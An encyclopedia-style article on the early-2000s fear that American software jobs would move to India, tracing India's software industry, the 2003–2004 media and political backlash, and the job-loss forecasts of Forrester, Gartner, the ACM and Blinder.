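# The early-2000s fear that American software jobs would move to India, and why it did not come true

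## Offshoring, Indian software services and the American software workforce around 2000

In the early 2000s many Americans expected their country's software work to move to India, where engineers would do it for much lower pay. India's software industry did grow enormously over the next two decades, but American software employment also passed its 2000 peak and kept rising. Within that workforce, the number of people employed as computer programmers fell by about half.

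### Offshoring and outsourcing

Offshoring means moving work from one country to another. Outsourcing means buying work from another company instead of doing it in-house. A company can do either without the other.

A bank that hands its programming to a supplier in India is both outsourcing and offshoring the work, which is usually called offshore outsourcing. The New York bank JP Morgan Chase, for example, was a customer of Cognizant, a software services company with its headquarters in New Jersey. According to Cognizant's *Form 10-K* for 2003, its annual report to American regulators, the bank provided 10.1% of Cognizant's revenue, and about 6,770 of the company's 9,240 employees worked in Indian development centres. Cognizant's closest competitors, Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro, were Indian companies that worked in the same way.

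A bank that opens its own office in Bangalore offshores without outsourcing, because the programmers work in India, as Cognizant's do, but are the bank's own employees. Goldman Sachs did this in 2004, and the office is now one of its main technology hubs. The industry used to call such offices captive centres and now calls them global capability centres.

Public debate at the time blurred these terms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote in *International Trade* (2004) that offshoring generally meant buying from abroad services, such as software programming, that an organisation used to produce or buy at home. Read strictly, that definition leaves out the captive centre. GAO also acknowledged that there was no commonly accepted definition and that people used the word for various kinds of trade and foreign investment. A panel of the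 National Academy of Public Administration found in NAPA (2006) that the profusion of terms had hindered understanding, and recommended keeping only three: outsourcing, off-shoring and off-shore outsourcing. Two counts of "offshored jobs" from these years may therefore be counts of different things.

### How India came to sell software

India's software exporters began by sending programmers abroad, and only later exported software written in India. In 1973 India limited foreign companies to 40% of any Indian firm, and IBM left the country in 1978 rather than accept a minority stake. Import duties of 135% on computers and 100% on software made it hard to write programs in India for foreign customers. Dossani (2005), in *Origins and Growth of the Software Industry in India*, traces the solution to 1974, when the American computer maker Burroughs asked its Indian sales agent, Tata Consultancy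 Services, to send programmers to the United States to install software for a customer. Other firms did the same, and their programmers worked at the customer's site under the customer's direction, an arrangement that critics called "body shopping". By 1980, 21 Indian firms were exporting a combined $4 million a year.

India had the people for this because it had trained more engineers than its own industry could employ. After independence in 1947, the government favored universities and technical colleges over primary schools in its education spending, and many of the graduates spoke English. Arora and Gambardella (2005), in *The Globalization of the Software Industry*, regard the surplus as crucial. Good engineers in South Korea or Taiwan had plenty of other offers. In India, where income per head grew by barely 2% a year between 1970 and 1990, they had fewer alternatives, and software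 firms could hire the best. As demand rose, approved places in engineering courses increased from about 60,000 in 1987–88 to about 340,000 in 2003, nearly 80% of them in privately financed colleges. The quality of the new colleges was uneven, and the large employers ran their own training.

The Indian government loosened its control of the software industry in two steps. A new prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, cut the duties on computers and software to 60% in 1984, and a software policy of 1986 freed the industry from licensing and let it borrow from commercial banks. The computing historian Aspray recounts in *The Role of Policy in the Rise of the Indian Software...* that the general economic reforms of 1991 then cut licensing requirements in related industries, let foreigners own a majority of a software company and allowed private firms to run their own satellite links. N.R. Narayana Murthy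 founded Infosys in 1981 and waited a year for permission to buy its first computer. Trimble (2008), in the business-school case study *Infosys*, reports that Murthy made more than 200 trips to government offices in Delhi for permits during the 1980s, and one in the following decade.

Scholars disagree about how much credit the state deserves for India's software industry. Saxenian (2001), in *Bangalore*, calls several of the policy changes indispensable. Dossani objects to the claim that policy created the industry, since private firms survived its first decade despite a hostile government. But Dossani also dates the industry's real growth from the mid-1980s and gives friendlier policy part of the credit, so the disagreement is mostly about the first ten years.

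The other part of his explanation is technical. Until the 1980s a program was tied to one manufacturer's machines, and programmers had to be near them. The spread of the programming language C and of Unix, an operating system that ran on many makes of computer, let a firm in Bangalore write programs on one kind of machine for a client who owned another. Programming could then be separated from the rest of the work, because once somebody overseas had fully specified a system, a programmer in India no longer needed to know the client's hardware or industry.

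In the 1980s Infosys sent code between India and America by courier and fax, while its teams in the two countries worked in parallel and struggled to keep their versions consistent. Texas Instruments, which had opened a subsidiary in Bangalore, got India's first satellite link for software exports in 1986, and Infosys had a direct line to the United States in 1989. During the dot-com years of 1998 to 2002, telecom companies laid far more international cable than anyone needed, and the price of international connections collapsed. By 2001, Trimble writes, telecommunications was no longer a significant part of Infosys's costs.

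The Year 2000 problem introduced Indian software firms to a much wider set of American companies. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, so companies everywhere had to check old code line by line before a fixed deadline. The work was tedious and easy to specify, and it suited the Indian firms' skills. New internet companies added to the demand. India had more programmers than the firms could send abroad, so the firms began to do part of each job at the client's premises and the rest in India. Aspray attributes this change to both necessity and growing trust. Infosys's revenue grew by more than 80% a year between 1998 and 2001, and offshore work overtook on-site work in India's software exports in 2001–02.

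American buyers still had no easy way to judge Indian suppliers, and certificates filled part of the gap. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had devised the Capability Maturity Model, which rates how systematically an organisation manages its software work, with Level 5 at the top. Indian firms worked hard to get the top rating. Infosys (2003), in its annual filing with American regulators, reported that 50 of the 74 organisations that had listed themselves at Level 5 in October 2002 were based in India. Because the scale measures management processes, a Level 5 certificate is only indirect evidence that a program works well, but it helped suppliers answer clients who assumed that cheap meant bad. The same filing cited an estimate by NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's own trade association, and the consultancy McKinsey of total savings of 40% to 60% for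 American and British companies.

### A typical contract around 2003

An American insurer that wanted a new system for managing its policies could hire a firm such as Infosys. On one job of this kind, more than 80 Infosys staff spent 20 months replacing several incompatible systems that the client had inherited through acquisitions. The table shows the stages of such a contract, based on descriptions that Infosys and Cognizant gave their investors.

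| Stage | What people do | Where, around 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and requirements | Work with future users to settle what the system must do | Client's site |
| Specification | Write the requirements down in enough detail to build from | Client's site |
| Detailed design | Work out the structure of the programs and data | Mostly India |
| Coding | Write the programs | Mostly India |
| Testing | Run the programs, find faults and fix them | Mostly India, with a return to the client's site to fit the system to its neighbours |
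| Installation and training | Switch over from the old system and teach the users | Client's site |
| Maintenance | Correct and extend the system, often for years | Mostly India, with a small team at the client's site |

Murthy's rule was to keep tasks that needed frequent contact with the customer on site and send the rest wherever skilled people cost least. After the first visits, the project managers went back to India to supervise the larger team, and a few colleagues stayed behind to coordinate and pass on the customer's changes. On an early project for General Electric's appliance division, three-quarters of the team was in India, and the on-site staff worked in day and night shifts and were constantly on the telephone clarifying specifications. Because of the time difference, programmers in India could run their work on the client's computers during the American night.

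In the 1980s Infosys found it nearly impossible to test software from India, because the tests had to run on the client's own mainframe. Once cheap links let a terminal in Bangalore connect to that mainframe, both testing and maintenance could move to India. Maintenance became a large part of the trade, bringing in 59% of Cognizant's revenue in 2003, against 41% for building new applications.

Decisions about what a system should do stayed close to the client, but the two companies did much of the technical design at their own centres, so the division was a little less neat than the common summary, "design here, coding there". Infosys counted system design among the tasks it performed mainly at its own centres. Some of those centres were in America, so the design work was not necessarily all done in India. Overall, 66.9% of the time that Infosys billed in the year to March 2003 was worked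 at its Indian centres.

According to Dossani's compilation of industry figures, India received 16.4% of world spending on custom application development in 2003, but less than 1% of spending on consulting, which included conceiving and planning systems. In the United States, development work paid about $25 an hour and consulting paid $80 to $120. Arora, Arunachalam and colleagues had described most of India's software exports as "fairly mundane services such as low level programming and maintenance" in *The Indian software services industry* (2001).

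### Programmers and developers in the official statistics

American statisticians make nearly the same distinction between software workers. The broadest official group, computer and mathematical occupations, includes programmers, developers, systems analysts, network administrators and support staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* page now describes programmers as writing, modifying and testing code, and turning developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow. Software developers design the applications and usually write code as well. Around 2000 the official name for developers was "computer software engineers", and many documents of the time use that term.

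The programmer's duties closely match the stages that the table above shows going to India, while the developer's include more of the work that stayed near the client. Forecasts of what offshoring would do to "programmers" and to "software workers" were therefore about different groups of people, though newspapers used the terms interchangeably.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the duties of programmers and developers overlap in some businesses, and that programmers may take on design tasks normally given to developers. A programmer whose employer sends routine coding abroad and asks her to write specifications instead may be counted as a developer, even though she has kept her job. A fall in the number of programmers can therefore include both lost jobs and changed ones, and the count alone does not separate them.

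### The boom and the start of the bust

Americans paid little attention to offshoring while work was plentiful. In the late 1990s, Year 2000 repairs, new internet companies and the telecom build-out were competing for the same people, and employers looked abroad for staff, bringing many Indian programmers to the United States on temporary visas. The American information-technology workforce was still probably eight to ten times the size of India's. Drezner (2005) argues in *Offshore Outsourcing* that there was more outsourcing in the 1990s than in the years of the outcry, and that hardly anyone minded because job creation was so strong. Then the Year 2000 work ended, and from 2000 internet and telecom companies began to fail. The research firm Gartner estimated in October 2002 that world spending on information technology would fall by 7% that year and stay flat in 2003. Companies that still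 had budgets looked for savings, and many venture capital firms began to require the start-ups they funded to use cheap labour abroad. Infosys's revenue rose from $414 million in the year to March 2001 to $754 million two years later. American software workers were losing their jobs over the same period, and economists spent years trying to separate the causes.

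## How widely the fear was expressed, 2002 to 2005

For the first two years of the slump, people outside the technology business heard little about software jobs moving to India. The economists Mankiw and Swagel (2005), in *The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing*, counted mentions of the word "outsourcing" in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and USA Today. They found fewer than 300 in each of 2002 and 2003, and more than 1,000 in 2004. The monthly average was about 20 until mid-2003 and about 50 by the end of that year. Mentions jumped in February 2004 and again just before the presidential election in November. The count measures attention more than fear, because it includes articles that dismissed the worry and articles about call centres as well as software.

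### The magazine covers

The trade press voiced the fear early. Vaas, a reporter for the computing magazine eWeek, told her readers on 1 February 2003 that it was "high time to be frightened" of losing their jobs to offshore outsourcing. She cited the research firm Forrester, whose forecast that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015 also appeared in BusinessWeek and Time.

BusinessWeek's cover line on 3 February 2003 was "Is Your Job Next?" The cover story, *The New Global Job Shift* (Engardio, Bernstein and Kripalani, 2003), reported that Bank of America had cut 3,700 of its 25,000 technology and back-office jobs in a year. Former managers and contractors said a third of those jobs were going to India, where work that cost $100 an hour in America cost $20. The bank replied that some of the work it sent to India would lead to no layoffs. The reporters also found chip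 designers, accountants and architects abroad working for American firms. But they blamed the layoffs chiefly on the technology bust, noted that only a tiny share of white-collar work had left, and thought it "too early to tell" whether the West should panic. The Harvard economist Robert Lawrence, a prominent free-trader, told them he still believed globalisation would make Americans better off, but that this was "no more than faith".

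Kripalani recalled in *The News Industry is a Public Service* that BusinessWeek's editors had turned down her earlier proposal for a story on the first Indian help desks and call centres. Americans were used to losing factory work to China, she wrote, but losing professional jobs to a poor country like India seemed outrageous.

*Nation Losing More Than Unskilled Work* (Gosselin, Los Angeles Times, 2003) explained why the prospect was so disturbing. In the early 1990s Bill Clinton and others had reassured Americans that losing "muscle" work would free them for better-paid "mind" work. Ten years later nobody could similarly reassure people whose mind work was leaving. "They took my education away," Vince Kosmac of Orlando told Time (2004). He had already moved from muscle work to mind work. He drove trucks for the Pennsylvania steel industry until it collapsed, then took a degree in computer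 science and worked as a programmer for nearly 20 years until that work dried up too.

Business leaders also gave warnings. In October 2003 Intel's chairman, Andy Grove, told a technology conference that India could pass the United States in software and technology-service jobs by 2010, according to Rediff's *India a major threat to US dominance* (2003). That could happen without the United States losing any jobs if India's industry grew faster. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, gave a similar warning that month and, according to CNN/Money (2003), used it to call for better schools and more government research spending.

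Wired, a technology magazine, put the subject on its cover in February 2004. According to a round-up that spring by Poynter, a journalism institute, the cover line was "Kiss Your Cubicle Goodbye: How India Became the Capital of the Computing Revolution". The article, Daniel Pink's "The New Face of the Silicon Age", contrasted a project manager in Mumbai with an American programmer who had lost his job after training his replacements. The manager earned about $11,000 a year for work that paid about $70,000 in the United States.

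Pink's conclusion was milder than the cover. He expected routine programming to leave the United States but design and invention to stay. Econlib's *Outsourcing* (2004) reprints a passage in which he compared the change to the earlier decline of steel, a story that in his view had "always had a happy ending". He also warned accountants and financial analysts that their jobs would be next. PTI's *Outsourcing of IT jobs to India good for US* (2004) reported that the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, argued in the same issue that the United States would gain in the long run.

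Many programmers found the article through Slashdot, a discussion site popular with them. *Jobs to India*, a post there by dumpster_dave, summed up the article as predicting that the economy would survive but "your job, as it is currently, will likely not", and that creative work would follow routine work abroad. The post drew 902 comments. An earlier Slashdot post, *A Thoughtful Look at Indian Outsourcing*, apparently about the same article, drew 1,772. In a later Wired article, Pink called outsourcing to Asia "overhyped in the short term, but underhyped in the long term", a line that Coding Horror's *Why Is Forever* quotes.

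Journalists took a closer interest after 9 February 2004, when they learned that the news agency Reuters would hire six reporters in Bangalore to cover American company announcements. The journalist who wrote Poynter's round-up had spent a year trying to interest colleagues in outsourcing to India, and now they were calling him. Around 1 March, Time, The Economist and BusinessWeek all ran cover stories on the subject within about a week of each other.

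Time ran the cover line "Are Too Many Jobs Going Abroad?" Its reporter, Jyoti Thottam, estimated that outsourcing, mainly to India, accounted for less than 10% of the 2.3 million American jobs lost over the previous three years, but she called the shift permanent. Once a job could be described in a "spec sheet", she wrote, an employer could contract it out to the cheapest supplier anywhere. Data entry had gone first, and she thought advanced engineering and design skills could follow once people understood them well enough to write them down, although Pink had treated design as the safe part of the work.

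The same week, Newsweek ran *Help Not Wanted* (McGinn, 2004), a story on the missing jobs. McGinn interviewed Hank Williamson, a technology administrator at a Virginia bank that had asked him to write down exactly how he did his job. Williamson took this as a sign that his work would go to India and began polishing his résumé. But Newsweek did not treat offshoring as the main reason jobs were scarce, and its subheading mentioned "a bigger culprit".

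### Lou Dobbs

From 2003, Lou Dobbs ran a segment called "Exporting America" on his CNN evening news programme. AP's *CNN Dobbs rails on against exporting jobs* reported in April 2004 that he gave it at least several minutes a night and sometimes ten, while the average story on a network evening newscast lasted slightly more than two. He kept a list of companies that had sent jobs abroad, which viewers helped to update, and said that CNN's parent company, Time Warner, was among the first names on it. He also wrote a book on the subject, and Mother Jones' *Exporting America* (2005) described him as a "fierce opponent" of outsourcing.

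Dobbs told AP that the United States as a whole would be heading towards a "Second World" category if the trend continued. He mentioned programmers mainly as examples, alongside factory workers and call-centre staff.

On 12 February 2004, James Glassman of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, debated the movement of jobs abroad with Lou Dobbs on CNN's *Lou Dobbs Tonight* (2004). Dobbs complained that companies were moving hundreds of thousands of jobs purely to find the cheapest labour. "Lou, that is called trade," Glassman answered, and said it was good for Indians and Americans alike. Dobbs said he had nothing against trade as long as both sides gained, and pointed to the American trade deficit of half a trillion dollars a year. Glassman thought the deficit showed only that the American economy was doing better than its customers' economies and was therefore buying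 more. Neither of them gave a figure for software jobs.

### Fewer jobs, or no profession

Most of these writers predicted that many jobs would leave, but a smaller group predicted that programming would disappear as an American occupation. Norman Matloff, a computer science professor at the University of California, Davis, had been saying so since the 1990s. In September 2004 he told readers of his e-mail newsletter that programming was "fast becoming extinct as an American profession" (Matloff 2004, *CS establishment finally admits it*). He blamed work sent to India less than foreign workers in the United States, many of whom held H-1B visas, which are temporary work visas for skilled people.

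Matloff was responding to an interview with James Foley, chairman of the Computing Research Association, which represents university computer science departments. Foley had agreed that it no longer made sense to become a programmer, because pure programming would continue to go abroad. But he expected Americans to keep the work of finding out what users needed and turning it into designs, and he advised students to combine computing with another subject such as biology or business.

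Matloff thought this division was impossible. He argued that nobody could do "big-picture design" without years of programming experience, so a country that gave up the junior jobs would later lose the senior ones. He repeated a story from the magazine Computerworld about a company that had always promoted its best programmers into management. It had considered outsourcing nearly all its application development, until it realised that within three to five years it would have nobody to promote.

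Some people who were doing the offshoring shared this worry. Rosen Sharma, whose Californian start-up employed 18 engineers in India, told Time that companies like his would always need senior people in America, but he asked where new graduates would find entry-level jobs. Foley's students and the programmers Matloff considered doomed faced the same offshoring of routine code. Foley and Matloff disagreed about whether the American industry could still train designers without that work, and in 2004 neither had evidence that settled the question.

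The extinction version reached a general audience on 14 October 2004. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Endangered species*, David Francis wrote that some experts expected American programmers to disappear "within the next few years". Those who disagreed, he added, still thought that many basic programming jobs would go abroad, leaving Americans to lead and manage software projects. USA Today reprinted the article, and it drew 1,361 comments on Slashdot under the post by CommanderData, in *U.S. Programmers An Endangered Species?*

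One commenter correctly complained that Francis had named no expert who expected the profession to die out. The three critics Francis quoted, including Matloff, were campaigners against work visas, and none gave him a date for the end of the profession. Other commenters wrote that communicating with distant colleagues cost more than the low wages saved, or that they had never met a programmer who only typed in someone else's design. But a former circuit designer recalled that his industry had moved manufacturing abroad first and design later. He had retrained as a programmer and now expected the same thing to happen again.

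The consultant Edward Yourdon had made a similar prediction in his 1992 book, *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, just before the boom of the late 1990s. During the slump that followed, he told the computing magazine Datamation that most research firms expected 10% to 30% of technology jobs to go overseas, and that none predicted the loss of 80% of programming jobs.

Several writers rejected even the milder prediction. Clay Risen wrote in The New Republic that no statistics showed a massive drain of America's best jobs. In his 2004 Foreign Affairs essay "The Outsourcing Bogeyman", the political scientist Daniel Drezner described most of the job-loss figures as vague and overhyped. A contributor to ACM Queue, a magazine for software professionals, pointed out that the average wage in information technology had risen by about 4% a year since 1999, twice the rate of inflation. He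 was more worried that the rumours were frightening students away from computer science.

Survey data gave some support to people who doubted that the jobs would leave. A blogger on Microsoft's site, in *Programmers as an Endangered Species... Hah!* (2004), cited a magazine survey of more than 49,000 developers in which only 3% of those looking for a new job gave offshore outsourcing as a reason. The blogger acknowledged that the survey may have missed people who had already lost their jobs.

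### The Mankiw affair

The fear became a national political issue through a few remarks by Gregory Mankiw, chairman of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. On 9 February 2004 the council published its annual Economic Report of the President, which included a short passage treating offshore outsourcing as ordinary trade, in which a country is better off importing what others can produce more cheaply. At the press conference Mankiw called outsourcing "probably a plus for the economy in the long run". He added that trade always caused dislocation and that the government should help affected workers find new jobs.

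Mankiw and his chief of staff, Phillip Swagel, later described the reaction in their paper. Reporters from the Financial Times, USA Today and The Wall Street Journal left the press conference complaining that there had been no news. The next morning the Los Angeles Times printed the headline "Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas" above an article the two economists considered balanced. Democrats picked up the phrase within a day. Senator John Kerry, who was about to win the Democratic nomination for president, accused the White House of wanting to "export more of our jobs overseas".

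Republicans joined in, and some of the harshest criticism came from those whose states had lost many jobs in the recession, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Offshore leave*. Representative Donald Manzullo of Illinois called for Mankiw's resignation, and Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House, said that Mankiw's theory had "failed a basic test of real economics". Mankiw wrote to Hastert that his own "lack of clarity" had left the impression that he praised job losses. Reporters treated the letter as a retraction, though he and Swagel maintain that it mostly restated what he had said at the press conference. President Bush, speaking in Pennsylvania on 12 February, acknowledged that some people were out of work because jobs had gone overseas, but he did not disown Mankiw's argument.

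Mankiw and Swagel were defending themselves, and their account harshly criticizes the headline and Mankiw's critics. They concede that Mankiw made a tactical error by mentioning the gains from trade before the people who lost from it. They also think outsourcing would probably have become a campaign issue without his remarks, because newspaper mentions had more than doubled before he spoke. The recovery had so far produced few jobs, and many voters blamed this on jobs going abroad.

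Kerry made the issue part of his campaign. He promised to end every tax break for "any Benedict Arnold CEO", after the American general who went over to the British in the War of Independence. In March 2004 he proposed limiting a rule that let American companies postpone tax on foreign profits until they brought the money home. The postponement would end for goods made in one foreign country and sold in another or in the United States. Mankiw and Swagel objected that companies sold nearly 65% of their foreign subsidiaries' output in the country where they made it, so the change would not affect most of it. Bush's campaign answered by accusing Kerry of "economic isolationism". Outsourcing remained a constant subject of advertising in Ohio, one of the states that would decide the election.

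Most economists, including three who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton, sided with Mankiw, as did many newspaper editorial writers. Two well-known dissents gave the fear some intellectual backing. In January 2004 the Democratic senator Charles Schumer and Paul Craig Roberts, a Treasury official under President Reagan, argued in The New York Times that the movement of capital across borders had undermined the case for free trade. Their examples were software engineers and radiologists. In September the Nobel laureate Paul Samuelson told the same newspaper that the usual defences of globalisation were "much too simple".

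Samuelson's paper showed that Americans could lose if China became better at making the goods it had been importing from the United States. Journalists read this as an argument against outsourcing. Mankiw and Swagel replied that the loss in his model comes from a fall in trade, because two countries that become more alike have less to gain from exchange. The model therefore offered little support to people who objected that there was already too much trade.

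### Bills and protest groups

State politicians had acted before the presidential candidates. By early 2003 New Jersey's legislators were working on a bill to stop the state from sending public jobs overseas, and the state senate passed it 40 to 0. The bill would not have stopped private companies, such as banks, from hiring Infosys. By February 2004 legislators in more than 30 states had introduced about 80 bills to limit offshore outsourcing, according to a Wall Street Journal count reposted by Softpanorama, a computing website.

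In the week of the Mankiw affair, Democratic senators proposed requiring companies to disclose how many jobs they were moving abroad, where and why. Three weeks later the Senate was debating a ban on spending federal money on offshore outsourcing.

Programmers formed groups including the Programmers Guild, the Organization for the Rights of American Workers and the Washington Alliance of Technology Workers. John Bauman, the founder of the Organization for the Rights of American Workers, had been out of work for 20 months and then took a job at 40% less pay. Much of the groups' lobbying was for Congress to restrict two visas, the H-1B and the L-1, which lets a multinational company transfer its own staff into the United States. They complained that employers did not have to look for Americans before hiring H-1B workers. Business groups, with far more money, were lobbying for more H-1B visas.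 John Miano of the Programmers Guild told The Christian Science Monitor that his opponents had "the best legislation money can buy", and that he saw so little future in programming that he was going to law school.

Newspaper interest fell after the November 2004 election but stayed above its level of two years earlier. In Newsweek's March 2006 cover package, "The New India", Keith Naughton wrote that the backlash had been "overdone" and that everybody was now winning. Salon's *Newsweek* (2006) described some of the articles as tone-deaf to the pain of American workers.

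## How the forecasts of job losses were made and how they fared

The forecasts behind the headlines were based on very little information, because nobody counted the jobs that American companies moved abroad. In *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*, a briefing for Congress written ten years later, Levine (2012) still found no such count. The nearest substitute was a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of mass layoffs, which from 2004 asked employers whether they had moved the work overseas. It covered only companies with at least 50 employees that laid off at least 50 people for a month or more, so it would have missed a bank that sent the work of ten programmers to Bangalore.

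Consulting firms supplied the missing numbers. Most of them also sold advice to the kinds of company whose plans they were forecasting.

### Forrester's 3.3 million

Forrester published "3.3 Million U.S. Services Jobs to Go Offshore" on 11 November 2002. According to a later GAO description, the analyst John McCarthy and his team took official employment figures for 2000 in 18 groups of service occupations and ranked each occupation on four factors that affect how easily work can move. They then assumed that a share of the jobs at each rank would move offshore by 2005, 2010 and 2015, with the share growing over time. For example, if they judged that 10% of an occupation with 500,000 jobs would leave by 2015, they added 50,000 to the total.

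The job counts came from government surveys, but the shares were the team's own judgement, so multiplying the two gave totals that looked far more exact than they were. Vaas's eWeek article put the computer-related part of the 3.3 million at 472,632 jobs. Datamation's *Nearly 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore* gave about twice that number for the same forecast, presumably because it counted a wider range of work. McCarthy told The Wall Street Journal that the estimates were only "educated guesses", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

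Forrester revised its forecast in May 2004, after its analysts had surveyed companies, met suppliers and made four trips to India. They reassessed each occupation by whether its work consisted of transactions or depended on knowledge, how far companies had automated it, whether people abroad had the skills, and how much suppliers would have to invest in those skills. They concluded that companies were moving work abroad faster than expected. Firms that had tried small projects were sending more work, and IBM and Accenture alone planned to add almost 9,000 jobs in India by the end of 2005.

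After eighteen months of new evidence, Forrester therefore raised its forecast for the end of 2005 from 588,000 jobs to 830,000. It raised its forecast for 2015 slightly, from 3.3 million to 3.4 million, and only because the government had updated its job counts.

The table shows the revised forecast. The yearly totals come from an earlier edition of Levine's briefing, Levine (2011), and the 2015 figure for computer jobs comes from Management Issues, a business website. The last column gives the average number of additional jobs per month.

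| End of | Service jobs moved so far | Computer jobs among them | Pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 315,000 | 102,000 | – |
| 2004 | 540,000 | 143,000 | 18,800 a month |
| 2005 | 830,000 | 181,000 | 24,200 a month |
| 2006 | 960,000 | 203,000 | 10,800 a month |
| 2007 | 1,100,000 | 228,000 | 11,700 a month |
| 2008 | 1,200,000 | 247,000 | 8,300 a month |
| 2010 | 1,700,000 | – | 20,800 a month |
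| 2015 | 3,400,000 | 542,000 | 28,300 a month |

The forecast implies that an average of about 21,400 jobs a month would leave after 2003 (3,085,000 jobs in 144 months). Half of the 3.4 million jobs were to leave in the last five years of the forecast, which were the hardest to predict in 2004.

Such a loss would have been very small for the American economy as a whole. According to official figures quoted by GAO, employers eliminated about 8 million jobs a quarter in 2002, or 2.7 million a month, and created nearly as many. The monthly losses Forrester forecast were less than 1% of the jobs eliminated. Levine reports that the economist Jagdish Bhagwati and two colleagues used a similar comparison to argue that the losses would be small even if the forecast was right.

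The comparison is less comforting for software workers, because a loss of 542,000 jobs would have been 19% of the about 2.8 million computer and mathematical jobs the government counted in 2001. Most of the 2.7 million jobs lost and replaced each month were in other lines of work, and a laid-off programmer could not easily move into them without a large cut in pay.

Even the number of jobs already lost was uncertain. Early in 2004 McCarthy estimated that the United States had lost 400,000 service jobs to offshoring since 2000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research organisation. A few months later Forrester's revision put the total at 315,000 by the end of 2003. IndustryWeek's *Numbers Deficit* reported that John Castellani, president of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, called Forrester's forecast one of several "squirrely predictions".

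Levine describes a 2007 study from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, that still used Forrester's forecast, combining it with other estimates. The study concluded that 246 American metropolitan areas would lose 2.2% of their jobs to service offshoring between 2004 and 2015. It predicted losses of between 3.1% and 4.3% in San Jose, San Francisco, Boulder and two other places with many technology or office jobs. Because the study relied partly on McCarthy's shares, its local estimates had the same weakness.

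### Gartner's one in ten

In July 2003 Gartner analyst Diane Morello predicted that one in ten jobs at American technology suppliers would move to poorer countries by the end of 2004. She predicted one in twenty for technology staff at the suppliers' customers, such as banks and insurers, so the one-in-ten figure did not apply to all American technology jobs.

Reporters also differed on how certain she was. InternetNews' *Gartner Says Tech Jobs Will Continue to Move Overseas* (2003) reported without qualification that the jobs would move, while the Los Angeles Times' *Report Looks at Tech Job Losses* (2003), a Reuters story, reported that they "could shift".

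GAO reports that Morello relied on conversations with technology suppliers and buyers about their plans. She applied the resulting percentages to an industry association's estimate of 10.3 million technology workers and arrived at 500,000 jobs, just under 5%. The association's definition was far broader than the government's. The same 500,000 jobs would have been about 18% of the official group of computer and mathematical occupations, so the forecast could look mild or alarming depending on which total was used.

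Around the deadline, Morello estimated that companies had offshored 5% or fewer of American technology jobs, Datamation reported. The top of that range matched her forecast. But she explained that American companies had created some of these jobs directly in India, so no American had lost them, and a forecast that counts them is not a forecast of layoffs.

She then predicted that 25% of American technology jobs would be in emerging countries by 2010, which meant at least a fivefold increase in six years. IDC, another research firm, expected nearly the same share by 2007. Moving that many jobs would have noticeably reduced employment unless new jobs replaced the old ones almost as quickly. Instead, American software employment passed its 2000 peak.

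### The ACM's estimate

In 2004 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, set up a task force to examine the competing claims. Computer scientists, economists and social scientists from several countries reviewed the existing studies and heard from experts. Their report, *Globalization and Offshoring of Software* (Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, 2006), estimated that offshoring had so far eliminated 2% to 3% of information-technology jobs a year.

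The Computing Research Association's blog post *ACM Job Study* (2006) quotes The New York Times' account of the report. According to that account, the same 2% to 3% was a forecast for the next decade or so, and the dire predictions were "greatly exaggerated". The task force expected the industry to create more jobs than it lost if American companies moved on to more valuable work.

The ACM's rate of loss was higher than Forrester's. Forrester expected 440,000 computer jobs to leave between 2003 and 2015, or about 37,000 a year, which was 1.3% of the computer and mathematical jobs of 2001. At the ACM's rate of 2% to 3% a year, between 18% and 26% of an initial group of jobs would be gone within ten years. The ACM's conclusion was still reassuring because its task force also considered the jobs that the industry would add, which Forrester had not tried to estimate.

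The ACM's figure was not an independent check on the consultants either. Aspray and colleagues acknowledged that almost all the available estimates came from consulting firms and were therefore open to question. They treated the highest estimates, 12 to 14 million vulnerable American jobs over 15 years, as an upper limit at best.

Four years later, the task force's co-chairman, Vardi, found no evidence in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited* that offshoring had measurably affected total technology employment in rich countries, though he had no doubt that many individuals had lost their jobs to it. This supports his task force's prediction about the balance of jobs lost and gained. It doesn't show whether the forecast losses of 2% to 3%, or Forrester's 3.4 million, were right, because total employment can rise whether few or many jobs leave.

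### Blinder's index of which jobs could leave

Other researchers estimated how many jobs companies could move, without predicting how many they would. In 2003 Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for occupations with features such as little face-to-face contact with customers, work that people could do over a network, and a wide pay gap between the United States and the destination country. They found 14 million jobs in such occupations, 11% of the American total, and called this an outer limit.

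The most influential estimate came from Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. In a 2006 essay in Foreign Affairs, he estimated that 42 to 56 million jobs, or roughly 30% to 40% of all American jobs, were potentially offshorable. He classified whole industries, so a factory's managers counted as offshorable along with its machinists, while a hospital's medical transcriptionists counted as safe. In Blinder (2007), *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, he redid the estimate by classifying individual occupations.

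His principle was that a service can move if a supplier can deliver it electronically over a long distance with little loss of quality. Data entry can be delivered this way, unlike a taxi ride. Whether a job can move does not depend on how much skill it takes, since a surgeon's work is as hard to move as a janitor's, while a security analyst's is easy to move.

Blinder took descriptions of about 800 occupations from O*NET, a database developed for the Department of Labor, and put up to three yes-or-no questions to each of them:

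1. Does the worker have to be close to a particular place in the United States? If so, the job went into the lowest band, with a score of 0 to 25.
2. If not, does the worker have to be close to the rest of the work unit? If not, the job went into the highest band, from 76 to 100.
3. If the worker does have to be near the unit, does the unit itself have to be in the United States? A yes put the job between 26 and 50, and a no put it between 51 and 75.

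| Band | Score | Occupations | Jobs in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Computer programmers, data-entry keyers |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Software engineers, most factory workers |
| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Network administrators, shipping clerks |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Nurses, child-care workers |

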